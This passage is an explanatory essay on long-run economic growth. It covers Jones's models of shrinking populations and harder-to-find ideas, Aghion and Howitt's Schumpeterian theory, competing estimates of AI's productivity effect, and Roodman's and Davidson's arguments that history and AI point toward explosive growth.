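Once the research share stops rising, growth could slow quickly, depending on β. Suppose technology grows by 2 percent a year and its long-run rate is 1 percent. With β at 3, growth falls halfway to the long-run rate in 14 years. With β at 0.2, the value for chips, it takes about 200 years.

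But the research share could keep rising for a long time. If one worker in a hundred does research today and the share grows by 2 percent a year, it will take 116 years to reach one in ten. Jones shows that this source of growth must end, but when it will end is much less certain.

Roodman raises the difficulty that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in output per person held steady. Jones can answer that Americans use ideas from around the world, so the relevant population is that of every country producing them, and that education and the research share were rising over the same period. Both points are reasonable, but it is a little suspicious that several temporary forces added up to growth of about 2 percent a year for so long.

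### When the population shrinks

Most growth models assume a constant or growing population. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asks what happens if the population shrinks. Fertility in many rich countries is already well below replacement. In 2024, the United Nations projected that world population will rise to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then start to decline.

A shrinking population can do only a limited amount of research. If the number of researchers falls by 0.5 percent a year, all their future research equals 1/0.005 = 200 years of work at today's level. In the idea production function with λ at 1, A^β rises in proportion to the total research done. If A is 1 today and at first grows by 1 percent a year, roughly the contribution of ideas in Jones's accounting, then with β at 3.1, each year of research at today's level adds 3.1 × 0.01 = 0.031 to A^β. Two hundred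 years' worth adds 6.2, so A^β can never exceed 7.2, and A can never exceed 7.2^(1/3.1), or about 1.9 times its level today.

The general formula, where g is today's growth rate of A and η is the yearly rate of population decline, is

final level of A ÷ today's level = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

Living standards in this example would not quite double, ever. The table compares it with a population that stays constant.

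| Years from now | Shrinking population: level of A | Growth rate | Constant population: level of A | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00% | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| 50 | 1.32 | 0.33% | 1.35 | 0.39% |
| 100 | 1.49 | 0.18% | 1.58 | 0.24% |
| 200 | 1.67 | 0.07% | 1.89 | 0.14% |
| Eventually | 1.89 | 0 | no limit | approaches 0 |

The two paths are close for the first century. Most of the slowdown comes from research effort no longer growing, and population decline makes only a modest difference until later. Forecasts for this century therefore depend more on how long research effort keeps rising than on exactly when world population peaks.

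The older models with β at zero also have a ceiling, but it is higher. With the same growth rate and population decline, technology would reach 7.4 times today's level. Living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet, after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. If people also forget useful knowledge as their numbers fall, living standards decline.

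A shrinking population can keep getting richer indefinitely by sharing the existing machines and buildings among fewer people only if it shrinks faster than that capital wears out. This seems unlikely, because Jones puts population decline at perhaps 1 percent a year or less and wear at 3 to 5 percent or more.

### More researchers, more births or machines

Many people who could do research never get the chance. Jones writes of "finding new Einsteins" in China and India, and among women whom earlier generations kept out of invention. If the number of researchers tripled tomorrow and then shrank by 0.5 percent a year, the ceiling in the example would rise from 1.9 to 2.6 times today's level. Bringing these people into research gradually could support growth for decades, but the supply of missed talent is finite, so this too is a level effect.

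Higher birth rates would remove the ceiling. In Jones's model, parents have fewer children than would be best for their descendants, because they have little reason to consider that their children's ideas may benefit everyone. The population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year when parents choose for themselves, but under the best policy it grows by 1.16 percent a year and income per person grows by 0.43 percent a year.

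Under that policy, people would spend 46 percent of their time raising and educating children, compared with an eighth in the model's starting position. Jones acknowledges that what counts as best is open to dispute when the policy determines how many people will exist.

In this model, even the best policy ends in stagnation if it is adopted after TFP growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent a year. By then, the stock of ideas is so large relative to the population that an extra person adds very little to it, and the benefit no longer justifies having more children. But in the model, TFP growth takes about 240 years to fall from 1 percent a year to that level.

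Jones says the results are not a forecast and lists several ways they could fail. Groups with high fertility could become a larger share of the population, as ultra-Orthodox Jews have in Israel, or medicine could greatly reduce death rates. AI could do enough research to keep growth going while the population falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same idea production function to rapidly growing AI research effort and arrives at more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress in a decade.

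## Aghion's case that innovation can keep growth going

In Jones's models, growth needs ever more researchers because each percentage gain is harder to achieve than the last. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Mokyr, assume instead that an innovation improves a product by the same percentage however good the product already is. In their model, a constant number of researchers can therefore keep growth going indefinitely. The growth rate then depends on how strongly firms want to innovate, which governments can influence.

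Aghion and Howitt began the work at MIT in 1987 and published it in 1992. They recall in *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics* that no growth model based on innovation existed when they were students. They took their central idea from Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in 1942 about creative destruction, in which innovations displace old technologies. Economists therefore call these models Schumpeterian.

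### From a race for profits to a growth rate

*What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013) sets out a simple version of the theory, with a fixed number of workers and a single product that goes into everything people consume. One firm has the best version of the product and earns a monopoly profit. Outsiders do research to try to make a better one. Whoever succeeds improves the product by a fixed proportion, drives the old firm out of the market and earns the profit until the next innovator does the same. The leading firm does no research because a success would partly replace profits it already has, while an outsider would gain the full amount.

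The average growth rate is

growth rate = p × R × ln γ

where R is the number of researchers, p is the chance that any one of them innovates in a given year, and γ is the factor by which an innovation improves the product. The arrival rate, p × R, is the average number of innovations per year. If an innovation improves the product by 20 percent and one arrives every ten years on average, growth is 0.1 × ln 1.2 = 0.1 × 0.182, or about 1.8 percent a year. With one product, that growth would come in occasional jumps. In an economy with thousands of products, each improving by 20 percent about once a decade, the jumps would average out.

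The number of researchers depends on how much an innovation is worth to the person who makes it:

value of an innovation = yearly profit / (interest rate + arrival rate)

The arrival rate appears here because the profit stops when the next innovation arrives. Suppose 17 of 100 workers do research, and each has a 0.6 percent chance of success per year. One who succeeds will earn a yearly profit of 25 times a worker's present annual wage. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that profit would be worth 25/0.05 = 500 years' wages if it were permanent. But the 17 researchers together have about a 10 percent chance each year of producing the innovation that ends it, so it is worth only 25/0.15 = 167 years' wages. A researcher's expected reward is then 0.006 × 167, or about one year's wage, the same as they could earn making the product. Nobody gains by changing jobs, so the number of researchers stays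 at 17.

Solving these conditions for R gives

R = (mγL − r/p) / (1 + mγ)

where L is the number of workers, r is the interest rate and m is the leading firm's profit as a share of its wage bill, 0.25 in the example. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Researchers | Years between innovations | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Each innovation improves the product by 30% | 18.2 | 9.1 | 2.9% |
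| The interest rate rises to 8% | 12.8 | 13 | 1.4% |
| Profit falls to 20% of the wage bill | 12.6 | 13.2 | 1.4% |
| The number of workers doubles | 39.7 | 4.2 | 4.3% |

The resulting growth could be slower than is best for society or, in principle, faster. Later innovators build on each success without paying for it, so research can be worth more to society than to the firm that does it, and firms may do too little of it. But part of an innovator's profit comes from taking the previous leader's customers, which adds nothing to output, so firms may also do too much.

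### Growth without more people

In the model, the tenth innovation is no harder than the first, so β in the idea production function is zero. The incentive to do research also stays the same, because each innovation raises wages and profits by the same 20 percent. If β were 3.1, the same 17 researchers would need about 86 years per innovation, instead of ten, by the time the product was twice as good.

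The last row of the table is a problem for the original model, however. In that model, doubling the workforce more than doubles the growth rate, because it provides more researchers and a larger market for each innovation. Young and Jones both found no such effect in the historical record.

Howitt and others dealt with this in the late 1990s by letting the number of products grow, as Young had done. If there are N products and each innovation improves only one of them, growth becomes

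growth rate = p × (R/N) × ln γ

An economy with 200 workers and two products then has 17 researchers per product and grows by 1.8 percent a year, just like an economy with 100 workers and one product. The size of the population no longer affects the growth rate, but the share of people in research still does.

Policy therefore has a much larger effect than in Jones's models. If a subsidy permanently raises research effort by a tenth, growth in the Schumpeterian model rises permanently from 1.8 to 2.0 percent a year, which makes the economy about 20 percent larger after a century than it would have been. In Jones's model with β at 3.1, the same subsidy eventually raises the level of technology by only 3 percent.

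### Is zero a special case?

Jones objects that constant research effort gives steady growth only if β is exactly 0, and that the theory gives no reason why it should be. The later versions require a second coincidence, that the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of products rose with the 0.9th power of population, each doubling of the population would add 7 percent to the number of researchers per product, and growth would keep speeding up.

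This objection matters less over a century, because a β near zero would be good enough for most purposes. Suppose technology grows by 2 percent a year today and research effort stays constant. After 100 years, growth would be 1.7 percent with β at 0.1, 1.4 percent with β at 0.2 and 0.3 percent with β at 3.1. The more serious difficulty is that Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 for the US economy.

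Aghion replied in a lecture early in 2026 that "ideas are harder to find in each field, but not overall", according to LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026). Chips and corn could each become harder to improve while researchers move on to younger fields where progress is still easy. This fits the evidence on single technologies, but it fits less well with Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy.

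Aghion could answer that something other than a shortage of ideas held TFP back, and Fort and colleagues give that some support by finding that patents per unit of research have been rising. But his answer also requires new fields to keep opening up without ever more people to find them. It therefore assumes that β is zero for discovering fields instead of for improving products. That may be true, but nobody seems to have shown it.

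### Competition and entry

In the basic model, tougher competition slows growth because it reduces the profit that innovators hope to earn. Studies published in the 1990s, including Stephen Nickell's, found instead that firms' productivity grew faster where competition was stronger. Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model in which established firms also do research, and a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead.

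Suppose two rivals with equally good products each earn $5 million a year. A firm one step ahead earns $10 million, and a firm one step behind earns nothing. Pulling ahead is worth an extra $5 million a year. If tougher competition cuts the profit of evenly matched rivals to $1 million, pulling ahead is worth an extra $9 million, so both have more reason to innovate. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A firm that is already behind has less reason to innovate, because catching up now brings in $1 million instead of $5 million.

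Which effect is larger depends on how many industries have evenly matched rivals. Where competition is weak, such rivals have little reason to pull ahead, so many industries stay evenly matched and more competition speeds up innovation. Where competition is already strong, leaders pull away quickly and the firms behind them do less to catch up, so more competition helps innovation less and may slow it. As competition increases, growth therefore rises and then falls, following an inverted U. Patents and competition can also work well together, since patents protect the profits of firms that innovate while competition reduces the profits of firms that don't.

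Aghion applied these ideas to whole countries in his December 2025 Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, which the *American Economic Review* published as *Nobel Lecture* (Aghion 2026). The lecture includes a model by Acemoglu, Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti in which a country grows partly by imitating frontier technology and partly by innovating. Suppose imitation closes 4 percent of the gap to the frontier each year, and the country's own innovations add 1 percent a year to its technology. When the country is at half the frontier's level, imitation adds 4 percentage points to annual growth. At nine tenths, it adds only about 0.4 points, so most growth has to come from innovation.

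Rich countries therefore need new firms more than poor ones do, and Aghion thinks Europe has too few. LSE reports that he blames risk aversion, fragmented regulation and the lack of a single European market for capital and services. He also wants better education, so that more talented children get the chance to become inventors, and Danish-style "flexicurity", which lets firms dismiss workers easily but gives those workers generous support and retraining. These policies would bring Europe closer to frontier growth. The case that they would also raise frontier growth itself and keep it higher depends on β being close to zero.

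### Dominant firms and the American slowdown

Profits motivate innovators, who can later use them to keep competitors out of the market. Aghion calls this the central contradiction in his theory and uses it to explain why US growth slowed after the internet boom.

Aghion and Bunel report in *AI and Growth* (2024) that US output per hour grew by 1.4 percent a year in 1984–95, 2.2 percent in 1996–2007 and 1.0 percent in 2008–17. They argue that digital technology raised productivity at first by helping a few very productive firms expand, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But in their view competition policy was too lax, and these firms came to control entire sectors, which discouraged new firms from entering. Aghion said in a talk in China in September 2026 that the fall in entry began around 2000, according to Ziniu News' *诺奖得主阿吉翁外滩演讲：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点，超过IT革命* (2026).

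In his Nobel lecture, Aghion offers this as an answer to "secular stagnation", by which he means slow growth in general, not Summers's theory of weak demand. He also draws on work by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, in which knowledge spreads more slowly from leading firms to the rest. Followers then fall further behind, and between 1980 and 2010 their gap with the leaders widened in many industries. This leaves fewer industries with evenly matched rivals, like those in the earlier example, that have a strong reason to innovate.

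Growing barriers to entry could explain why growth fell to 1.0 percent, which Gordon's explanation of the same years does not. If the internet boom had simply run out, growth should have returned to about 1.4 percent. But the financial crisis, which began in the same period, could also explain the difference. This account also doesn't explain the larger slowdown around 1970, which happened long before any of these firms were dominant. And concentration is ambiguous evidence, because an industry can also become concentrated when its best firm serves customers better.

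If Aghion is right, stronger competition policy could reverse at least part of the slowdown, though it probably would not raise growth much above the roughly 2 percent a year that the United States had before.

He sees the same danger in AI. A few large companies dominate cloud computing, and the market for the graphics processors that run AI systems is also highly concentrated. Aghion and Bunel point out that large technology companies have dominated AI from the start, whereas internet firms became dominant only after some years of growth. Aghion concludes his Nobel lecture by saying that AI could add considerably to growth and employment if governments adopt appropriate policies.

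### One formula, two forecasts

How much AI could add is a question that Aghion and Acemoglu have both tried to answer. Acemoglu's estimate, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), is about a tenth of Aghion and Bunel's, although they use the same formula. The gain in TFP over ten years equals the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, times the share of those tasks where using AI is profitable, times the saving in labour costs, times labour's share of the value produced. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the two calculations side by side:

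Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Acemoglu's inputs give a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's give 6.8 percent, or 0.68 points a year. Their first three inputs are 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5 times as large as Acemoglu's, which together make their result about ten times as large.

Aghion and Bunel disagree with Acemoglu most over how many tasks AI can affect. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up substantially, while Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study that used a broader test, comparing AI with the abilities jobs require. Their figure is also a share of tasks, and they assume that the share of GDP is similar.

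Acemoglu's second input, 23 percent, comes from research on computer vision. It is the share of vision tasks for which US firms would find AI worth its cost at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel rightly object that using this number for a ten-year forecast assumes AI will not get any cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as they had been, the share rises to about 50 percent within ten years. If costs fall by half each year, it reaches about 80 percent.

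To estimate the labour saving, Acemoglu averages a 14 percent gain among customer service workers and a 40 percent gain in professional writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel use 25 percent for customer service, the level the gain reached after a few months, and add a study in which programmers gained 56 percent. All of these experiments tested AI tools from 2023 or earlier, so they provide little evidence of what current systems can do.

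Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 points a year with the lowest plausible inputs to 1.24 points with the highest. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?*, which also models how industries buy from one another, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points. In more recent scenarios from the MIT Stone Center, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues use a similar formula for the six years to 2030. Their gains work out at 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10 points a year, depending on how capable AI becomes and how widely firms use it.

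Aghion and Bunel check their figure against two earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the US during the internet boom. Electricity took about thirty years to have this effect, because factories had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines and rearrange the work around separate motors. In both cases growth fell back afterwards.

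The formula cannot produce a change of growth regime, whatever numbers go into it, because it counts only cost savings on tasks that people already do. Once firms have made those savings, growth returns to its old rate. If AI could do every existing task at no cost, Aghion and Bunel's version, with labour's share at 0.57, would give a gain of 57 percent, or about 4.6 percent a year for ten years and nothing after that. This is large, but the yearly rate is still far below Davidson's threshold of 30 percent. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it would be unreliable in such an extreme case. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for presenting the calculation as an estimate of AI's overall effect when it leaves out the most important channels, such as faster research.

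Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that they leave out AI's effect on the production of ideas, which they expect to raise the growth rate permanently. In 2024 they called the size of this effect difficult to quantify. By September 2026, Ziniu News reports, Aghion expected new ideas to add at least another 0.4 points a year, for a total of about 1.08 points a year over the next decade. Adding that total to frontier growth of 2 percent would shorten the doubling time of output per person from 35 years to about 23.

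Whether the extra 0.4 points would last depends on β. If β is close to 3, the boost fades unless the AI research effort keeps growing. Aghion has also worked with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on the more extreme case in which machines do all the research and growth can keep accelerating.

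## Roodman's case that history points to hyperbolic growth

Gordon, Jones and Aghion mostly work from the last 150 years, when growth in the leading countries was fairly steady. David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, started from the last twelve thousand years, when growth sped up enormously, and asked where that pattern leads. Others had already tried this with population figures. A 1960 paper by von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot projected that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

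### A formula that worked for thirty years

Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. Their best fit to 24 population estimates was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

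Because the exponent is almost one, population roughly doubles each time the number of years left before the end date halves. The end date had a margin of error of five and a half years. The population biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that the choice of 13 November was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula with the population figures that Roodman uses.

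| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |

For three decades population ran slightly ahead of the formula. It was still ahead in 1987, when Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. Population fell behind in about 1993, and the gap then widened quickly. Statistics Times's projection puts population at about 8.33 billion on 13 November 2026, and the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 8.2 billion for July. Under the formula, population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026). At the actual growth rate of 0.83 percent a year, doubling would take 84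 years.

The formula failed because people chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for society to hold its population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, which is roughly where it is now. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that this was the real message of their paper and that the doomsday date was never a serious forecast.

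A refit with data up to 2023 moves the singularity only slightly, to 2030. But Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that this curve fits only the years from 1700 to 2000. Population grew more slowly before then, on a different curve, and has since fallen below this one.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why larger populations grew faster, using the loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. If technology's growth rate is proportional to population, and population always rises to the level that technology can feed, then population's growth rate is also proportional to population, so the scale effect, B, is around 1.

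Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. At that value, doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by about 2.3. But the data for this estimate stop in 1960, so they leave out the fall in birth rates that made von Foerster's formula fail.

Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the joined landmass of Africa, Europe and Asia. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them. As predicted, Africa, Europe and Asia together had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the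 inhabitants had died out.

This evidence is striking, but it covers only five cases, and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain the same ranking. Roodman considered fitting his own model to separate regions before 1500, which would have provided independent tests, but he found the figures for the Americas too few and too uncertain.

### From a growth rate to a date

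Roodman applies von Foerster's equation to GWP because he considers output a better guide than population to a society's capacity for innovation. The growth rate, g, is then s × Y^B, where Y is GWP and s is a constant. When Y rises by 1 percent, g rises by B percent. Since Y grows at rate g, g grows at rate B × g. It follows that 1/g falls by B every year. Growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, so the singularity is 1 / (B × g) years away.

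Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55. If growth starts at 3 percent a year, 1/g starts at 33.3, falls by 0.55 a year and reaches zero after 61 years. His data end in 2019, so the singularity would come in 2080.

But the date he reports is 2047, only 28 years after 2019. For the formula to give that date, growth in 2019 would have to have been 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent. In his data it was 2.9 percent. The two rates differ because his model predicts growth from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate.

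This short formula leaves out the full model's random shocks and depreciation (the gradual loss of productive capacity). Neither closes the gap, because Roodman estimates that depreciation is negligible today, and shocks delay the typical date by only about three years.

### When every input grows with output

Roodman's paper is dated June 2020, and he posted it on a preprint server in May 2026. One of its two models has no randomness and is meant to show what standard growth theory implies when nothing comes from outside the economy.

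Output in this model depends on technology, capital, population, skills and a fixed stock of natural resources. People use part of each year's output to build up the first four. Roodman bases the shares roughly on world spending: 25 percent of output goes to capital, 20 percent to keeping people alive, 4 percent to education and 2.5 percent to research. Some of each stock also wears out, dies or is lost every year. Solow's model has a similar form, but the economist chooses the growth rates of technology and labour.

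An example from Roodman's essay, extended here by one generation, shows why growth speeds up. The economy starts with one unit of each input, and each unit of output adds one unit to every input over a generation. Ideas bring increasing returns, so output is the square of the number of units of each input.

| Generation | Units of each input | Output | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | – |
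| First | 2 | 4 | 4 times |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 9 times |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 49 times |

Growth would stay steady only if the growing difficulty of research exactly offset these increasing returns. With almost any other values, growth either accelerates without limit or gives way to decline. Roodman uses two simulations to show that a small difference in starting values can determine which happens. Population starts at 1 in both, and the other inputs start at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The economy with the higher starting values barely changes for a long time and then explodes around 1800. In the other, depreciation outpaces investment and the economy never takes off.

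Jones's argument that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out such an explosion. Roodman recalculated β from Bloom and colleagues' US data, measuring research by spending adjusted for consumer prices, and got 4.0 instead of 3.1. In his model, growth explodes as long as β is below 10.

That limit depends on population growing when output grows, which largely stopped happening after the demographic transition. Roodman includes a small effect of technology on family size, but it is too weak to stop population from exploding along with everything else. If fewer inputs respond to output and his other settings are unchanged, his condition for instability gives much lower limits.

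| Inputs that grow with output | Growth explodes if β is below |
|---|---|
| Technology, capital, skills and population | 10 |
| Technology, capital and skills | about 2.6 |
| Technology and capital | about 1.4 |

With β at 4, growth explodes only in the first case. Much of the disagreement between Jones and Roodman is therefore about whether population, or a substitute for human labor such as AI, grows when output does.

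### Shocks at every moment

Roodman could not fit four interacting inputs to a few dozen rough estimates, so his second model follows GWP alone. He justifies this by showing that, as the larger model approaches an explosion, each of its variables behaves more and more like the single-variable equation. At every moment,

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B − depreciation + a random shock

The mathematics comes from finance, where economists use similar equations to describe prices that fluctuate all the time.

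Von Foerster's kind of curve fitting finds the smooth curve that passes closest to the data and treats each deviation from it as a separate error. If a plague pushes output below the curve in 1350, the predicted output for 1450 doesn't change. But a smaller economy has fewer people and resources for inventing things, so the loss would delay later growth too. Roodman's model includes this lasting effect of shocks. If someone had invented the wheel a thousand years earlier, for instance, later breakthroughs could also have come much sooner.

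Kremer's method was a partial solution because it predicted growth from each date to the next. But it added a single error to each interval and ignored how shocks within the interval build on one another. This matters because the data are so unevenly spaced. Roodman's first two figures are 5,000 years apart, and the last two in his preferred series are nine. A model with shocks at every moment gives consistent predictions for both intervals.

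It also makes the estimates more precise. Roodman generated thousands of artificial histories with a known value of B and tried to recover that value. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

Roodman hoped that randomness would also make an explosion possible instead of inevitable, but an explosion remained almost certain. In his preferred version, the chance that the economy never explodes, starting from its size in 2019, is about 1 in 10^69. This figure assumes the equation is right and stays right, so it doesn't account for the chance that the equation is wrong.

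### What the estimates show

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP data. The explosion year is the median, so half of the model's possible futures explode earlier.

| Data | B | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
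| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version for two reasons. Language emerged about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and probably changed how ideas spread, so a single equation may not fit the periods both before and after it. Yearly data may also mix long-run growth with short-term fluctuations around the trend. Using yearly data puts the predicted explosion 19 to 26 years later.

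The preferred version fits history well in one respect. When Roodman simulates ten thousand paths from 10,000 BCE, actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The version that starts a million years ago does much worse, giving a 98 percent chance that the economy never takes off. Either humanity was extremely lucky or, more likely, the model leaves out something important.

Errors in the ancient figures make little difference to the date. Roodman lowered all the figures in line with their uncertainty, which cut the oldest ones by nearly two thirds and the newest by about 1 percent. B fell to 0.49 and the explosion moved to 2050. Raising them in the same way gave a B of 0.62 and an explosion in 2043.

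Roodman also tried a different set of historical estimates, by the economist Brad De Long, which end in 2000. With these, B was 0.52 and the predicted explosion date was 2022, which has passed. When he ended his own series in 2000 for a fair comparison, the predicted date was 2031. Adding the years up to 2019 moved it to 2047. The predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019, which is a poor record for a model that people might use to predict when growth will explode.

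The result also changes when Roodman fits the model to population instead of GWP. The estimate of B is then 0.56, less than half of Kremer's 1.22, and the median explosion year is 2175. Roodman thinks the fall in birth rates probably explains the delay.

All of these checks use the same equation, so they do not settle whether such rough data can support it, or whether history was instead a series of separate jumps, as the economist Robin Hanson proposes.

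### Where history departs from the model

Roodman also tested whether any period broke with what came before. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated many paths up to that date. Roodman reports that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of these paths, so the early industrial revolution was a considerable surprise given the history before it. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the earlier burst of growth. Output was at a low percentile for all four dates since 1990.

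High and low results come in runs, whereas they would be scattered at random if the model were correct. This suggests that growth has phases that a single equation doesn't capture. All four versions of the model fail a statistical test for this kind of pattern.

The table shows the recent shortfall more directly. The middle column gives the growth rate that Roodman's preferred estimates imply for the economy's size at the start of each period, leaving out shocks.

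| Period | Implied growth at the start | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.33% | 0.31% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1950–1973 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 2019–2025 | 7.1% | 3.0% |

Growth after 1950 was much faster than the rate the model implied. Since 1973, the implied rate has more than doubled as the economy has grown, while actual growth has stayed between 3 and 4 percent. According to the model, the world economy should now be growing more than twice as fast as it is.

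The shortfall is weaker evidence against the model because the model allows for large shocks. Roodman's estimates imply that a typical one-year shock in 2019 would raise or lower output by about 10 percent, but in his own data, yearly growth has stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent since 1950. He tied the size of the shocks to the size of the economy partly because this made the equation solvable, and he acknowledges that it may lead the model to misjudge how random history has been.

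Half a century of growth below the trend could still be a pause. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and says it is hard to know whether this one is permanent. But falling birth rates are a specific reason to think the old pattern has ended, at least until something else replaces population growth.

### A sign of instability

Roodman takes the projections as "indicators of the long-run tendency of the human system to diverge", and does not expect infinite output in 2047 or ever. Output could rise sharply, fall sharply or do some of each. If the old pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion of some kind, and he considers AI its most plausible cause. His claim about instability is much weaker than a forecast with a date, and his evidence supports it better. The claim depends only on the feedback from output to inputs, not on the exact value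 of B.

An infinite result also suggests that the model leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up. Real inventions take time to spread, but in the model each improvement instantly helps to produce the next. Adding delays would prevent infinite output, though output could still become enormous. The model also fixes the share of output that people invest in each input, although they would probably change it if the economy began to grow by 30 percent a year.

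The model also leaves out the energy and natural resources that production uses up. In the model with several inputs, Roodman lets the stock of natural resources vary. It starts out plentiful and renews itself by 0.1 percent a year, while production depletes it in proportion to output. At first the economy is so small that resources accumulate, which makes the explosion come about a thousand years earlier. Output then rises so fast that depletion outpaces renewal, resources run down, and output falls to almost nothing.

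This collapse rests on assumptions as rigid as those behind the explosion. People in the simulation keep using the same amount of resources per unit of output even as resources run out, and they never conserve them or switch to cleaner energy. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. He presents it to answer the objection that models of accelerating growth must be wrong because output cannot be infinite. With limited resources, the same feedback speeds up growth for centuries without output ever becoming infinite.

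## The case that AI could make growth explosive

Growth can explode in Roodman's model because population rises with output, a link that has mostly disappeared in reality. Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI could substitute for the missing population growth. He concluded that growth above 30 percent a year is plausible this century but far from certain.

That is about ten times the recent rate. Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the pace with two older technologies. Britain and the United States took about 70 years to electrify, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021, 3.5 billion people had smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken four years.

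### The loop that broke

Davidson attributes the long acceleration in growth to a feedback loop between population and ideas. In Davidson's example, every hundred new ideas allow the population to double. A small population takes 3,000 years to come up with the first hundred, the larger population that results takes 1,000 years to come up with the next hundred, and the one after that takes 300 years.

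The demographic transition broke the loop in the richer countries around 1880. If the loop had caused the acceleration, the growth rate at the frontier should have stopped rising soon afterwards, and it did. Davidson therefore counts the steady growth of the past century as evidence for the theory.

AI that can do human work would restore the loop. Davidson uses laptops to explain why. The first billion good laptops make many people more productive, but the tenth billion adds little because nobody is left to use them. If AI can also do the user's work, extra computers remain useful.

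Growth may instead have stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson checked this against several growth models, in which growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, even with research as difficult as it has been. This supports his explanation, but only for people who already trust that kind of model.

Roodman's model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. The date is that early partly because the model overstates current growth. Davidson does not rely on Roodman's dates. He built a version that starts from actual growth and changes the rate each time output rises by 60 percent, based on past changes. This version puts explosive growth about 40 years later. He thinks such extrapolations are trustworthy only if AI can replace human workers.

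### Thirty percent, give or take a lot

Davidson gave these probabilities for growth in world output per person over the rest of the century:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 30% a year, for over ten years | about 30% |
| More than 5% a year for over twenty years, but no explosion | about 8% |
| Average growth of 1.5–5% a year | about 25% |
| Average growth below 1.5% a year | about 40% |

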